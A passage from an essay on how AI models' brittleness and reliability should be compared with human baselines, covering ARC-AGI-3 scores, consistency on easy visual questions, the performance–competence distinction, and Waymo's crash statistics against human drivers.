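By November the results were very different. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, quotes ARC Prize results in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup, according to his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

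A model could score 70.3%, as Astra did, by completing every level but taking 19% more actions than the baseline. It could also get this score by matching people on most levels and failing the rest, which would make it much more brittle than a model that was only slightly slow. The score is therefore not the percentage of games Astra solved.

An agent called SARBLOH, which writes Python programs to plan its moves, shows the second pattern. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes a run in which it completed 143 of the 183 levels in the 25 public games. On two-thirds of the levels it completed, it took no more actions than the human baseline. But it failed the other 40 levels, and its overall score was 59.4%. The public games are easier than the private ones, so this score isn't comparable with Astra's.

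Counting actions also favours programs in one respect, because the foundation doesn't count calculations between moves. An agent that has worked out the rules can test thousands of sequences in its own code before making one move. People can plan ahead too, but not on that scale.

ARC-AGI-3 has no familiar version, so it measures how well a player copes with something new, not how much a practised skill suffers when a task is altered. Some early experiments came closer to testing brittleness. Researchers wrote software to help models play three of the public games, then tried it on the others. A program from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but the score stayed at 0% in another game.

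The rise since March may partly reflect practice on similar games. The foundation believes this happened with the two earlier ARC tests, which used static puzzles. While solving one, Google's Gemini 3 correctly used the test's number code for colours without having been told it. Keeping the games private prevents a model from memorising answers, but training on many similar games would still make new ones more familiar. Many of the human test-takers had presumably played video games too.

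### Getting easy questions right every time

The five best models on *Humanity's First Exam* averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time, compared with 96% to 98% on a single try. Visual questions accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. One shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that each group of four questions contains an original and three versions with different wording, objects or layout. GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent model, at 92.4%.

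Kelly and colleagues say in their abstract that people can easily solve the tasks, but they give no human score there, either for a single try or for consistency. The 85.8% alone therefore doesn't show that models are less consistent than people.

Rare slips add up when every answer has to be right. Someone who is right 96% of the time, with mistakes scattered at random, will get four questions in a row right only 85% of the time (0.96⁴). At 98%, the figure is 92%. The five models' consistency scores, from 80.5% to 92.4%, are close to this range. The models also got at least one answer right in four tries for every group, so their mistakes look more like scattered slips than an inability to answer certain kinds of question.

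People sometimes get easy questions wrong too. Lewis and Mitchell included some very simple ones to check that their volunteers were paying attention. Across the three experiments, they rejected 10 of 809 people (about 1%) for failing these checks, although everyone knew they would not be paid if they failed. This suggests that people are more reliable than the models on very easy questions, but the checks were probably easier than finding the third letter of every word in a neon sign.

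The causes of mistakes matter as well as their frequency. Hergert and colleagues asked seven models about short lists, and the most accurate was wrong only about once in 900 questions. A bored person might do no better. But the models' mistakes often depended on the order of the three or four words in a list, which would presumably have little effect on a person's mistakes.

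## Which people should machines be compared with, and on what terms?

The right comparison depends on what someone wants to know. A researcher who wants to find out whether a machine's failures are unusual should compare it with people who are just as far outside their own training, while a buyer deciding whether to use the machine should compare it with whoever would otherwise do the job. The two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions about the same machine.

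### Tax returns, leases and boilers: an invented example

Suppose a company trains a model mainly on tax work and then tries it on two other jobs. The table gives invented scores for the model and three kinds of people.

| Task | Model | Tax accountant | Average adult | Specialist in that task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing a tax return | 90% | 92% | 40% | 92% |
| Finding unfair terms in a lease | 75% | 60% | 38% | 93% |
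| Working out why a boiler has failed | 60% | 35% | 35% | 95% |

The model loses 30 points between the first task and the last. It looks very brittle compared with the specialists, who lose nothing, but robust compared with the accountant, who loses 57. The average adult loses only five points, but starts with little skill to lose and scores below the model on every task.

The specialists' scores stay high across the tasks because each specialist works only in their own field. An accountant prepares the tax return, a lawyer reads the lease and a heating engineer looks at the boiler. These scores can't show how people cope with unfamiliar work, but they are the right comparison for a customer with a broken boiler, who can call a heating engineer.

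It isn't always clear which column a published claim about people belongs in. The ARC Prize Foundation's statement that people can solve all of its games is closest to the specialist column, because different people may have solved different games.

### The charge of a double standard

A model may well be called brittle for failing outside its domain, although we wouldn't say that of an accountant who can't diagnose a boiler. Buckner (2021) argues in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* that critics often measure machines against an inflated picture of human ability, a bias he calls anthropofabulation. He compares it to mistakes that psychologists made with animals, as in some studies where children took a test on a caregiver's lap while chimpanzees faced strangers from behind Plexiglas.

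People also excuse some errors in other people that they don't excuse in machines. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a slip, and nobody concludes that she doesn't know the past tense of "swim". Firestone (2020) uses this example in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* to separate competence, what someone knows, from performance, what they do on a given occasion. Tiredness, a poor memory or an awkward test can lower performance without reducing competence.

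Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, argue that researchers apply the distinction between performance and competence to language models almost entirely in one direction. These researchers warn that a model may score well without understanding a task, but seldom consider that it may score badly despite having the ability. They consider both possibilities with people, since a student may pass by cheating or fail because of nerves.

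In 2022 Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people were better than language models at matching subjects to verbs in sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

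Firestone suggests three ways to make tests fairer: giving the machine human limits, giving people the machine's limits, or adapting the task to each. The third has changed a result that bears on brittleness. People can recognise an aeroplane from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy drops sharply when the patch is below a critical size. Networks' accuracy seemed to decline gradually on the same patches. However, the researchers had selected those patches by testing people. When another team selected patches by testing a network, the network's accuracy also dropped sharply.

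A fair test, one that allows for a machine's limits, can also confirm that the machine lacks an ability. In 2018 Junkyung Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks, now old, to judge such things as whether two simple shapes were the same. On one problem that people learned from six examples, the best network was still little better than guessing after a million. Firestone found no unfair disadvantage that could explain the failure, since the networks chose between the same two answers as people and the images were clear.

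The charge of a double standard is convincing when the question is what a machine can do under good conditions. It is weaker when someone has to rely on the machine, because a wrong answer does the same damage whether it comes from a slip or from ignorance. Companies also sell general-purpose models for work in almost every field, while human experts usually offer services only in their own, so it is reasonable to test the models across all the work they are sold for.

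### Are people generalists?

The complaint that nobody expects one person to master every field assumes that people are specialists. Two prominent AI researchers disagreed about this in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun, who was about to leave Meta, said on a podcast that human intelligence is highly specialised and its generality is an illusion. He gave the example of chess, which he said people are bad at because they don't have enough memory to search through many sequences of moves.

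Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. By "general" he meant that a system could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it remarkable that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all.

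LeCun and Hassabis were mostly answering different questions. LeCun compared what people can do with what is possible, while Hassabis described what people could learn. Studies of transfer support LeCun's point about the skills people already have. SF, the student who learned to repeat 79 digits, could still repeat only about six consonants. But with another year or two of practice he could perhaps have learned a method for consonants, which is closer to what Hassabis meant.

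People or machines that can eventually learn a new skill can still be brittle in one they already have. Hassabis applied his definition to both brains and large AI models, so it doesn't separate people from machines.

LeCun later co-wrote a paper arguing that evolution specialised human intelligence and that people can't see their own blind spots, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*. If that is right, test designers will tend to choose tasks that people can do, which would make human ability look broader than it is.

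### Recovering from mistakes

One can accept all this and still argue that people handle failure better than machines, because they learn from a mistake right away and ask for help. When Dubey and colleagues turned a video game on its side, for example, players soon adjusted.

This advantage seems to have narrowed. High scores on ARC-AGI-3 in late 2026 show that the best models can also work out a new game's rules as they play. And people don't always adjust quickly. London taxi drivers, for example, took a long time to learn their way around Canary Wharf.

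People don't always ask for help when they need it. The American internists who misdiagnosed most of the harder cases generally didn't ask for more consultations on them. Some machines do have help available. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has remote staff who can step in when a car has trouble. Testing the car alone could give different results from testing it with its staff, just as GPT-4 did better on shuffled alphabets when it could run code.

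### How reliable are people in ordinary life?

Vance's *Humans are very reliable agents* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a stronger case for people. Vance argues that tests of AI usually measure average performance, whereas jobs such as driving require a machine to match people in the worst cases. American drivers have about one death per 100 million miles. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, the rate of fatal decisions is:

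1 ÷ (100,000,000 × 100) = 1 in 10 billion

Vance cites a text-generation project that was designed for high reliability but still failed about three times in 100,000. A similar calculation for airline pilots, assuming 100 chances per flight to cause a crash, gives about one fatal mistake per billion chances.

These estimates are deliberately rough, but the comparison has a deeper problem, which several readers raised in the comments. A driver doesn't make 100 life-or-death decisions per mile. Most bad decisions do no harm because the driver corrects them, another driver brakes or the road has a wide shoulder. Suppose drivers make a mistake once in 10,000 decisions and one mistake in a million kills someone. There would still be only one death per 10 billion decisions, even though a driver would make a mistake every 100 miles.

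The figure therefore measures drivers together with their cars and roads. Lohn makes a similar point about dangerous work in general, where designers have spent a century making systems safe against the mistakes that people make. A machine that makes fewer but different mistakes could still cause more accidents. Vance's comparison is thus a poor measure of ability. But a driverless car has to use the same roads, so people's safety record on them is still a fair standard for deciding whether to allow it.

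### Driverless cars on average and in unusual cases

Waymo now provides more than half a million rides a week, though in 2022 Vance could still describe driverless cars as stuck in permanent testing. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) gives the company's figures for more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. According to those figures, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries, and 95% fewer that caused serious injuries or deaths, than human drivers in similar conditions.

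On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions, but on November 11 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways.

A machine can perform well on average and still have a serious weakness in rare conditions. Suppose people crash 10 times per million miles on ordinary roads and 20 times per million in construction closures, while a driverless car crashes 2 times per million on ordinary roads and 1,000 times per million in closures. If one mile in 10,000 runs through a closure, people average about 10 crashes per million miles and the car averages about 2.1. The car has 79% fewer crashes overall, but its crash rate in closures is 50 times that of people.

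These numbers are invented, and Waymo's real rate in closures could be far lower. Human drivers presumably enter closed lanes sometimes, so a researcher would need to know how often they do to judge whether Waymo's cars are unusually brittle there.

An independent study supports the low average crash rate but found that results varied by city. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) compared about 50 million driverless miles with human driving in the same four cities from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower overall, 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The data end before Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025, so the study can't show how safe those trips are.

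The 270 million miles can't show much about the rarest accidents either. At one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over that distance.

Three cars entered the same closure, which also points to a difference between a fleet and a population of drivers. Lohn notes that human operators differ from one another, which gives some protection against all of them failing in the same way. Cars with the same software lack that protection. But engineers can test one piece of software far more thoroughly than anyone could test every driver, and a successful correction can reach the whole fleet, though Waymo's corrections after similar incidents in May evidently weren't enough.

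Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, favours a higher standard for machines. He told Sataua that people expect robots to be better than humans, and that driverless cars will have to be "magnitudes safer" if they are to expand. The risk that a single flaw could affect thousands of cars at once is a better reason for such a standard than public expectations. But a standard that kept cars with far fewer injury crashes than human drivers off the road would also lead to avoidable deaths.

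### Which driver?

The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. One commenter on Vance's post wanted to compare driverless cars with rested, attentive drivers instead. Another replied that the average would be the right standard if robots replaced every driver, but that a robot taxi mostly replaces a taxi driver, who probably isn't drunk.

Waymo has tested its system against a better-than-average driver. In *Collision avoidance effectiveness of an automated driving system*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues simulated 16 dangerous situations based on fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. They compared the system with a model of a sober driver who always watches the danger, and they acknowledge that no such person exists. Waymo's system avoided 12 of the collisions, and the ideal driver avoided 10.

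The difference of two collisions could easily be chance. The simulation also had the ideal driver approach each danger just as Waymo's system did, so it tested only the last-moment response and not the foresight that might have prevented the danger. A newer model from Waymo (2026), developed with Delft University of Technology, can also simulate how a careful driver anticipates and avoids trouble. That makes it a better standard for unusual situations, though it is still the company's own model of a good driver and not a group of people.

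### What a human baseline should report

A reader can judge a comparison only if the researchers describe the people in it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, calls for researchers to report how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited. It also calls for their scores, the resources they could use, and any differences between their test and the model's.

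A comparison with qualified people can mislead if they aren't working under their usual conditions. *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive* (Collins, 2024) describes a study that compared ChatGPT's answers to 195 medical questions with answers physicians had posted on Reddit. Raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, but only 22% of the physicians'. The physicians were answering strangers on a public forum, presumably in their spare time and without pay. The result shows that ChatGPT gave better answers than people get on Reddit, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT gave better answers than doctors give their patients.

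Researchers should also report the instructions, practice, time and pay given to participants. Instructions and practice explained the apparent human advantage on nested sentences. Time can matter just as much, as it did when people had only a moment to recognise rotated objects. Pay affects how hard people try and whether they finish, as Dubey and colleagues found with the hardest version of their game.

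The rules for counting failures have to match as well. People leave about half of all car crashes unreported, while driverless-car companies have had to report even minor scrapes. Before comparing the two, IIHS researchers therefore estimated that a person would probably have reported only 22% of 736 driverless crashes to the police.

Researchers should report the spread of people's scores as well as the average, on both the familiar and the altered task, so that readers can see whether a machine scores below nearly everyone or only below the best.

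Under the STREAM standard, developers who have no human baseline should explain why and provide another point of reference, such as experts' judgments. Those judgments may be a poor substitute for a test, as they were when chess experts predicted how many masters would find the shorter checkmate.
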